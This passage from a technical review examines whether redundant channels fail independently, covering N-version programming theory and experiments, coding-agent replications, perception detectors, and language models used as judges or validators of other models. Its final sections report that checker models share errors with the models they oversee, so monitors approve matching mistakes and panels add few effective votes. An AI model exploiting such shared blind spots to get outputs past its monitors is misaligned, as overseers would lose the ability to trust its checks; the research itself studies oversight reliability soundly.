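0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴,

which is about 83 times as high.

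One program's failure is evidence that the demand is hard. In this example, 91% of an average program's failures occur on the hard 1% of demands, so if the first program fails, the second program's chance of failing on the same demand rises from 0.11% to about 9%.

The second program is still worth having, because the pair fails about one-eleventh as often as a single program. That gain depends mainly on what share of programs fail on the difficult demands. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which most failures come from rare demands on which 60% or 70% of programs fail. In that example, a single program fails with probability 0.0058 and a pair with probability 0.0037, which is a poor return on the cost of a second team.

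The same problem weakens majority voting. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs with an average pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would have to vote to bring the system's pfd below 10⁻⁹. The answer is five if the programs fail independently, but seventeen with a spread of difficulty that they thought realistic. They had no data on real difficulty and guessed the spread, so the seventeen is only an illustration.

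They also found that adding versions can make a system less reliable. If more than half of all programs would fail on an input, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In one of their examples the best number of versions is seven, and in a more extreme one a single program is more reliable than any vote.

### Making the hard demands differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens when a manager forces the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and the chance that both versions fail is

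E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose that each method still finds 1% of demands hard, but a different 1%. Each program is exactly as reliable as before. The remaining 98% of demands are easy for both, and the joint failure probability is

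0.98 × 0.0001² + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

This is about a sixth of the independent figure, and nearly 500 times lower than for two programs built by the same method.

However, the result is very sensitive to overlap. If the two methods share a tenth of their hard demands, the joint probability rises to about 10⁻⁵, roughly eight times the independent figure. To do better than independence, the methods must share less than about 1% of their hard demands. An engineer claiming this would need to know a great deal about which demands are hard for which method, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify such a claim for a real application.

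Because (θ₁ − θ₂)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of two unmixed pairs, one from each method. Mixing equally good methods is therefore sensible even when nobody can say how much it helps. But if the second method produces sufficiently unreliable programs, two versions built by the first method can be safer than a mixed pair, even when the methods have very different weaknesses. Two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can also beat a pair of better ones. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where forced diversity can even make the system less reliable.

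Negative correlation does occur in practice, at least between individual faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a small reactor protection program. Some pairs of faults never caused a coincident failure, because one program could only be wrong by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0. Other pairs of faults in the same programs caused coincident failures far more often than expected by chance.

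### What a small correlation costs

The two models describe average pairs of programs, but an assessor has a particular pair. If its channels have pfds p₁ and p₂, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The formula follows from treating each failure as a variable that is 1 when the channel fails and 0 when it works. Such a variable has variance p(1 − p), and a covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations.

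When failures are rare, a correlation that would look negligible in most fields dominates the result. For two channels that each fail on one demand in 10,000:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both fail | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 0.001 | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ | 101 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁻⁵ | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |

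A developer would have to show that the correlation is below 0.001 to claim even 10⁻⁷ for this pair. The programs in the first worked example have an 83-fold excess of joint failures with a correlation of only 0.09.

The joint probability also has limits that hold whatever the correlation is:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The rate at which two reliable channels fail together can be as low as zero, and it cannot exceed the failure rate of the better channel. So where either channel alone can make the system safe, adding a second one never increases the number of missed demands, though it may add false alarms. Majority voting can do worse than a single version. If three versions each fail on one demand in 10,000 and their failures overlap in the worst way, the majority is wrong on 1.5 demands in 10,000.

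An assessor can narrow the range a little by testing each channel separately on different classes of demand, which for a car might be motorways, junctions and car parks. The assessor multiplies the two channels' failure rates within each class, then averages the products according to how often each class occurs. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a developer should not claim a joint failure rate lower than this average. The true rate is probably higher, because the calculation accounts for differences in difficulty between classes but not within them, and some junctions, for example, are harder than others.

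### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling, but nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first such experiment, which involved 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine.

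Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million random inputs. A separate program, already run through several million tests, supplied the right answers. Each program produced 241 results for each input, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

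The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. That excess is far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together as often as mathematically possible, at the rate min(p₁, p₂). One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of those inputs. A system that used the two as alternatives would therefore have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

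Several students had made the same subtle errors. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This would be expected if difficulty comes largely from the problem, as Eckhardt and Lee assume.

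Error masking, which Bishop describes, can make versions fail together even when they don't contain identical mistakes. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if any of several conditions is true. An error in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. If the others are all false on just 1% of demands, then every visible failure of either version must fall within that 1%. The two versions will then fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if their errors are completely unrelated. The launch program contains many conditions of this kind, so Bishop thinks it may be something of a worst case.

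The experiment led to a bitter dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They said that the specification was too short, the acceptance test too easy and the development process too loose, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults.

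In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that had reported a failure rate. They added that none of the critics' experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles had tested for independence. One of those experiments used a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers little room to differ. A later experiment led by NASA, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently, using 20 programs and a more controlled process.

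Knight and Leveson were clearly right about independence, but their critics had a better case about the development process. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment, with stricter rules and much heavier testing, fewer versions shared faults and an average trio of programs failed about 13 times less often than a single one. In the NASA experiment, an average trio failed only about four times less often. The comparison is rough because the programs and tasks were different, but it suggests that diversity works best among versions that are already well made, so it is not a good reason to spend less on each version.

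In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, single programs failed on average on 700 inputs in a million, while trios that took a majority vote failed on only about 40. If the programs had failed independently, as the simple theory assumes, the trios would have failed on about one. Voting still removed roughly 94% of failures, which people who cite the experiment against redundancy often leave out. Results varied considerably around these averages, and some trios were less reliable than some of the single programs.

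Much larger samples show a similar pattern. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Van der Meulen (2008) used more than 2.5 million programs that people around the world had submitted to a programming contest website for over 1,500 problems. Pairing two reliable programs reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average, while unreliable programs failed almost independently. A plausible explanation is that careless mistakes are scattered throughout a program, and once programmers have removed them, the remaining faults are concentrated in the parts that everyone finds hard. Pairing programs written in different languages helped only a little more. However, the contest problems were small, and the languages used (C, C++ and Pascal) are fairly similar.

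### The same experiment with coding agents

Cost was always a major objection to N-version programming, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap that people have started experimenting with generating many versions. The lower cost does not guarantee that those versions will fail on different inputs.

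In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, systems that use a language model to write, run and correct code. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The agents included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and the languages were Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs.

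Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

One program makes the excess look smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986. It failed 10,469 times, far more than any other, and so accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected under independence, but none of its failures actually coincided with another program's. Without it, about 30 coincident failures would be expected, and the observed 429 is about 14 times that.

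Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and combined the outputs of each group by voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups had no failures. They consider this the strongest case so far for using coding agents in this way.

The result is less impressive on a closer look at the numbers. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed on a different set of 10. A trio that contains at least two of the 18 fails on all 419 inputs, and there are 5,406 such trios. Another 46 contain both members of the other pair and fail on 10, which leaves 11,844 with no failures, as Ron and colleagues report. So voting removed every failure that only one program in a trio had, but when two members had the same fault, it removed none of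 the failures that fault caused.

Much of the improvement in the average also comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, voting reduces the average only from 173 failures to 136. The students' programs gained far more from voting than the agents' programs, although the agents produced a larger share of perfect programs.

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the 419 inputs have a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375, which means a single program has a 37.5% chance of failing on them. A random trio has a 31% chance, and five programs would lower this only to about 27%. A pair that takes a safe default action whenever its members disagree would do better, because it is unsafe only if both are wrong, which is true of about 14% of pairs. This works only where a safe default exists, and a car in fast traffic may not have one.

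The shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so those programs gave the wrong answer. The specification was clear about this, but the task was hard. The specification was ambiguous about another condition, which involved angles, and some programmers chose a reading that gave different answers in borderline cases.

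This is one experiment on one small program, with one attempt per combination. The agents' models may have learned from overlapping text and code, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible source of shared mistakes. Overlapping training data is also a reason to expect correlated errors in perception systems and in language models that check each other, where researchers have measured the correlation directly.

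Comparing the agents' programs before release would have been more useful to a developer than using them in a vote. Thirty of the 48 did not have the geometry fault, so running a few of them on the same inputs would probably have produced a disagreement, and a programmer could then have found and fixed the fault. Bishop reports that researchers found 31 of 33 known faults by comparing the three reactor protection programs. A similar comparison of the students' launch programs found 18 of 27, as many as more laborious methods did. Comparison cannot reveal a mistake that every version makes or a specification that requires the wrong thing. Bishop therefore suggests that diversity may be worth more at the level of the whole system, for example in two protective systems that work on different physical principles.

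## How often do different perception systems make the same mistake?

Developers of learned perception have more ways to create diversity than the programming teams of the 1980s had. The easiest is to train the same network again from different random starting weights. They can also change the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its training data or its training objective (the score that training is designed to improve). Outside the network, they can change the type of sensor or the task. As an example of a different task, Cheng and colleagues describe networks that compute a steering angle directly from a camera image, without first listing the objects in the scene. They also suggest getting some information from outside the car, such as a radio signal from a traffic light confirming its colour.

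In experiments, changing the starting weights reduces shared errors very little. Of the changes tested, using a different type of sensor seems to reduce them the most, but camera and lidar detectors still miss the same objects more often than they would by chance.

### Networks that read the same images

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They paired one common network with each of the others and counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. Most comparisons used models of similar accuracy (74% to 78%) so that differences in skill would not distort the count. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights shared the most errors. The overlap shrank as the second network also differed in its training settings, then its architecture, then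 its training objective, and then its data set.

Combining the two networks whose training differed most brought the largest gain. Separately, they were right on 76.5% and 75.5% of the images, but together they reached 83.4%. The difference in training data probably explains part of this gain. CLIP, whose training images came from a separate collection, did better on man-made objects, while the other network did better on nature.

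Experiments with much smaller networks were less encouraging. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for pictures. Changing the architecture or how the starting weights were chosen made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 and 0.65.

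The lower correlation did not make the pairs safer, because the networks trained on separate data were also less accurate. This is odd, since Gottschalk and colleagues report giving every network the same amount of data. If the two networks in a pair are about equally accurate, the published figures imply a 6.5% chance that both misread a letter, whether their training data is shared or separate. For the pictures, the chance that both are wrong rises from 22% with shared data to 26% with separate data. The two halves of the data also came from a single collection, with the same sources and labelling rules, and splitting one data set is probably a weak substitute for collecting a second one in a different way.

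Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train directly for independence by penalizing one network whenever it repeated the other's error. A mild penalty cut the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A heavy penalty cut the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Giving each network a different view of the object worked better. Five networks learned to recognize three-dimensional digits, each from its own angle. Each was right only 70% to 82% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25, and at least one of the five was right on 97% of the digits. Another five networks, all given the same images of letters, were each right about 91% of the time, yet at least one was right on only 96% of the letters.

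Some systems compare the answers of two networks and stop if they differ, so the dangerous case is when both networks give the same wrong answer. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) measured how often this happens on 10,000 handwritten digits, using two types of network. In one pair, the first network misread 1.6% of the digits and the second 0.42%. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to misread less than one digit, but they gave the same wrong answer on 19. The comparison still caught more than half of the better network's errors, though it gave no answer on 1.6% of the digits.

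### Several object detectors in a simulated car

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested N-version programming for machine learning on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. They mounted five cameras 30 cm apart on the front of the car and recorded 2,000 images from each in one simulated town. They then ran seven object detectors on the images, using the simulator's data as the correct answers.

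Their main measure is coverage, the share of objects that at least one version handles correctly. The objects include false boxes, which a version handles correctly by not drawing them. Coverage is the best result that any method of combining the versions could achieve. YOLOv8n, a widely used detector, reached 80.6% alone. The table shows the results of adding a second version. The last column, calculated from their published figures, gives the share of one version's failures that the other also had, averaged over the two.

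| Second version | At least one version right | Failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on a camera 30 cm away | 84.5% | 80% |
| YOLOv5n | 84.5% | 77% |
| YOLOv11n | 85.5% | 77% |
| SSD | 84.7% | 72% |
| RetinaNet | 90.0% | 59% |
| RT-DETR | 90.4% | 52% |
| FCOS | 92.2% | 45% |

If the versions failed independently, the figures in the last column would be around 20%. A second YOLO model added little more than a second camera did. Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures cover more of each other's errors, but there are exceptions. SSD hardly helped YOLOv8n, although their architectures differ, yet SSD and FCOS made the best pair, with 92.9% coverage. A developer would therefore have to measure each pair rather than rely on descriptions of their designs.

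Coverage rose by less with each added detector, from 90.4% with two to 93.2% with three, 95.0% with four and 95.6% with five. All five detectors failed on the remaining 4.4% of objects, whereas five independent detectors that each failed on a fifth of objects would all fail together on about 0.03%.

Coverage also overstates what a working system would gain, because the system has to choose an answer without knowing which version is correct. The best single model scored 0.588 on mean average precision, a standard score for detectors that runs from 0 to 1. Four models reached 0.609 when the system kept every box that at least half of them drew, but five models scored only 0.559. Combining all five cameras by the same rule was worse than using the central camera alone, partly because objects appear in different positions in each camera's view or are hidden behind something.

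The method used to combine the systems' outputs can cancel the redundancy. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a lidar experiment in which four networks voted on each detection, but every detection had to start from a box drawn by the first network. If the first network missed a car, the system missed it too, even if the other three had found it.

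Sometimes a simple majority vote is no better than the best single network. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) combined three networks trained on the same set of German traffic signs. The best network alone was right on 98.13% of the signs, and the majority vote on 97.88%. A weighted vote, which accounted for each network's confidence and its record of dangerous errors, reached 98.40%.

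### Cameras and lidar

Different sensors give the channels different raw information, so their errors have fewer causes in common. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured what overlap remains. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from real streets, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects, the lidar detector 39.8%, and both missed 31.2%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 21%. Their figures by distance allow the same comparison at each range:

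| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

These rates are not the probability of a collision, because they include objects that were largely hidden and count a box in the wrong place as a miss. Counting misplaced boxes penalises cameras, which judge distance less precisely than lidar. The second sensor is clearly worth having, since within 10 metres the lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed.

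The correlation between the misses is about 0.5 beyond 50 metres but 0.16 within 10 metres, which is much lower than for the networks that read the same images. But joint misses exceed the rate expected under independence by the largest factor, 1.8, at close range. As with pairs of programs, a given correlation raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when single failures are rarer, so the independence assumption may become less accurate as detectors improve.

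Both sensors have trouble with small and distant objects. In one of the patterns that Cao and colleagues extracted, both detectors missed the same 82% of distant pedestrians who reflected few laser pulses. But the sensors' strengths differ by type of object. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Cao and colleagues could not examine weather or lighting because the data sets describe these for whole scenes, not for each object.

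A second camera detector would probably help less with distant pedestrians. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares three camera and three lidar detectors on pedestrians from nuScenes. The camera detectors got worse with distance in nearly the same way, while the lidar detectors differed more from each other.

A separate camera channel would keep working when lidar fails, but many cars feed both sensors into one network, which may depend mostly on one of them. Two sensors therefore do not always provide two channels. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports tests of such networks with simulated lidar faults, such as a narrower field of view. The performance of TransFusion, a well-known design, dropped sharply because it uses lidar to propose where objects might be and treats the camera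 image as extra help.

Redundancy helps when a fault affects only one sensor, as when low sun blinds a camera but radar still measures distances correctly. Faults can also affect separate sensors together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar, describes how software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. It also describes faults in which bad conditions outside add to wear inside a sensor. The results can look like ordinary clutter, so the system may accept them as real objects. The classification does not include how often such faults occur, so it shows where independence could fail but not by how much.

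### Why better accuracy does not show that rare errors are independent

An ensemble, a group of models whose outputs a system combines, can be much more accurate than its members and still share their most dangerous errors. Suppose that two pedestrian detectors each fail on 5% of scenes. Most of these failures are independent, but both detectors always fail on the same unusual 0.1% of scenes. They then fail together on about 0.34% of scenes. Adding a third detector of the same kind lowers the figure to 0.11%, but adding more cannot lower it below 0.1%. A test on 2,000 images would contain about two of the unusual scenes, too few to reveal this limit.

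Perception systems can make the same mistakes when their training data have the same gaps. If neither data set includes people lying in the road, both detectors may miss them, even if their architectures differ. Two companies' detectors can also share failures if the companies buy pictures from the same few cities or start from the same pretrained network. Tests are least likely to include the scenes that are rarest in the training data.

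Labelling errors are harder to detect. If labellers leave out pedestrians who are more than half hidden, every network trained on their labels may learn to ignore such pedestrians, and a test with labels from the same source will count the omission as correct. If one AI system labels the data for both channels, its mistakes affect both.

Errors made with high confidence are especially likely to coincide. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images into eight groups by how confident the two networks were. The networks' errors had correlations of 0.99 to 1 in the most confident groups, compared with about 0.2 to 0.5 in the least confident group. Some of the confident "errors" may be right answers that both networks gave on mislabelled test images. But real errors of this kind are the hardest to catch, because the system can't detect them from low confidence or from disagreement between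 the networks.

Measuring the correlation directly also requires a lot of test data. For two channels that each fail on one demand in 10,000, a joint failure rate near 10⁻⁸ requires a correlation of no more than about 10⁻⁴. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of demands, so reducing it to 10⁻⁴ takes at least 10⁸ demands, and several times that for high confidence. A direct test of the whole system would need about as many. Gottschalk and colleagues, who derived this result, conclude that redundancy might reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most, given the lowest correlations they observed.

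The demands must also resemble those the product will face. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* notes that nuScenes and KITTI, another public set of driving recordings, do not represent any particular product's operating conditions. So although the overlap that Cao and colleagues measured is good evidence that camera and lidar errors are related, a carmaker could not use their 5.2% in its own safety argument.

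Even a valid measurement can become outdated when developers retrain one of the networks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe this effect in a network that detects attacks on computer traffic. Further training raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but among the 170,603 test sessions it misclassified 784 that it had previously got right. At 99% accuracy it made about 1,700 errors in total, so nearly half were new errors of this kind, which Bloomfield and colleagues call regression faults.

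In a car, an updated camera network might start missing objects that the lidar channel also misses. The pair would then be less safe, even though the camera network scored better on average. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this on real sensor channels, but they found regression faults in ensembles too. They still recommend diversity in sensors, training data, software tools and teams, provided that nobody assumes the failures are independent.

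### When an attacker chooses the input

All of these rates describe demands that arise by chance. An attacker can search for an input that makes the system fail and use it repeatedly, so a failure that would almost never occur in normal driving can become routine. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer.

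An input designed to fool one network often fools others trained for the same task, so an attacker may not need access to the network in the car. This transfer is less reliable between very different networks, which gives diversity some value as a defence.

Gao and colleagues tested three traffic-sign networks, and a majority vote among them, against attacks of different strengths. A weak attack hardly affected the networks or the vote. Under the strongest attack they tried, the three networks were right on 42%, 51% and 51% of the German signs. The majority vote was right on 62%, down from 98% on the unaltered signs.

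The majority vote also made more of the most dangerous errors, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80. Under the strongest attack, it made 324, compared with 169 for the best single network. One likely reason is that the system used the weakest network's answer when all three disagreed. The weighted vote reduced the number to 48 with about the same overall accuracy, so the voting rule mattered more than the number of networks. Gao and colleagues report no attack aimed at the vote itself, and such an attack might cause more errors.

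Researchers have also trained the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses, so that an input designed to fool one member is less likely to fool the rest. This helps most against attackers who cannot inspect the ensemble. It is a much weaker defence against an attacker who knows all the members and can search for an input that fools them all.

Using different sensors makes attacks harder, because altering a camera image does not change the lidar reading. But a physical object in the road affects both sensors, and researchers have made objects that both camera and lidar detectors fail to recognise. The likelihood of such an attack depends on what the attacker knows and wants, so developers cannot estimate it from the error rates of the separate channels.

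## Can one language model check another?

People cannot read everything that language models now write, so developers often have a second model check the first. The second model may act as a judge that marks an answer right or wrong or scores it. Several models may vote as a panel. Or one model, the generator, may propose a plan or a piece of code that another, the validator, must approve before the system acts on it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that model judges grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply reward signals for training and monitor systems in operation.

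All these arrangements depend on the checker failing on different inputs from the model it checks. If both make the same mistake, the checker approves it, and that approval looks the same as approval of a correct answer. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a design with three language models: a classifier, a policy generator and a validator. The only basis for assurance they see in it is diverse redundancy, so the design's value depends on how often the models are wrong together.

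### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

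Part of this excess probably comes from the questions. Exam writers include tempting wrong options, and people who don't know the answer would also choose those more often than the others.

The rate also rises with accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models that are each one standard deviation below average accuracy choose the same wrong option about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. A likely reason is that more accurate models, like the more reliable contest programs described earlier, make few careless mistakes, so their errors fall mostly on the questions with the most tempting wrong options.

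Shared errors distort the grades that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each provider and graded the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same errors. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions that it had got wrong.

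Developers often try to avoid bias by not letting a model judge its own output. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues calculated

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

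where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A κ of 0 therefore means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). The judge marked far more answers as correct than these scores would suggest, so it probably approved many wrong answers from both models. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

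Forecasting gives an even higher figure, but it needs more caution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise". But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives every forecaster a similar error. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

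### What a vote adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language inference data sets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two hypotheses. Each of these items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

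Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide about as much information. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The results for accuracy were similarly poor:

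| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody can tell which judge is best without knowing the right answers. But even weighting the votes by each judge's measured accuracy hardly helped. The best reliable method of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated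 pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

Ambiguous sentences do not explain most of the effect, though some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of them, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4 and 5.8.

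A benchmark on Colombian law gave a similar result with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Still, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points above the average model's 74.6%. Voting may therefore help users who don't know which model is best, but users who can test the models first would do better to use the one that scores highest.

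Some of the shared errors had causes that no mixture of models could remove. Several questions referred to a document the models had not received, and others depended on court rulings issued after the models were trained. One question had an answer option that contradicted itself.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer them. This is weak evidence, because each question has only four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

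*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows how much the share of questions that every model gets wrong, β, can depend on the question format. If a system's final answer is always one of its models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to routers, which pick a model to answer each question, and to cascades, which start with a cheap model and move to a stronger one when confidence is low. Chen put 79 graduate-level science questions to a range of models. With multiple-choice options, at least one model was right on every question. Without the options, every model was wrong on ten of them, so β rose from zero to 12.7%. A panel of five language models graded the free answers, so errors that the graders share could have affected the second figure.

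Chen's 67 models, from 21 providers, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which puts β at 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%. The size of this gap is uncertain with just 17 such problems, but mathematically, correlations between pairs cannot determine β. Suppose that three models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each is wrong on ten, and every pair is wrong together on four. Then β is 4% if those four questions are the same for every pair, but zero if each pair has a separate four, because the three models are then never all wrong on the same question.

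The example also shows that voting can work badly even when β is low. In the first case, the majority is wrong on only four questions. In the second, two of the three models are wrong on 12 questions, so voting does worse than a single model, even though a perfect router would answer every question correctly.

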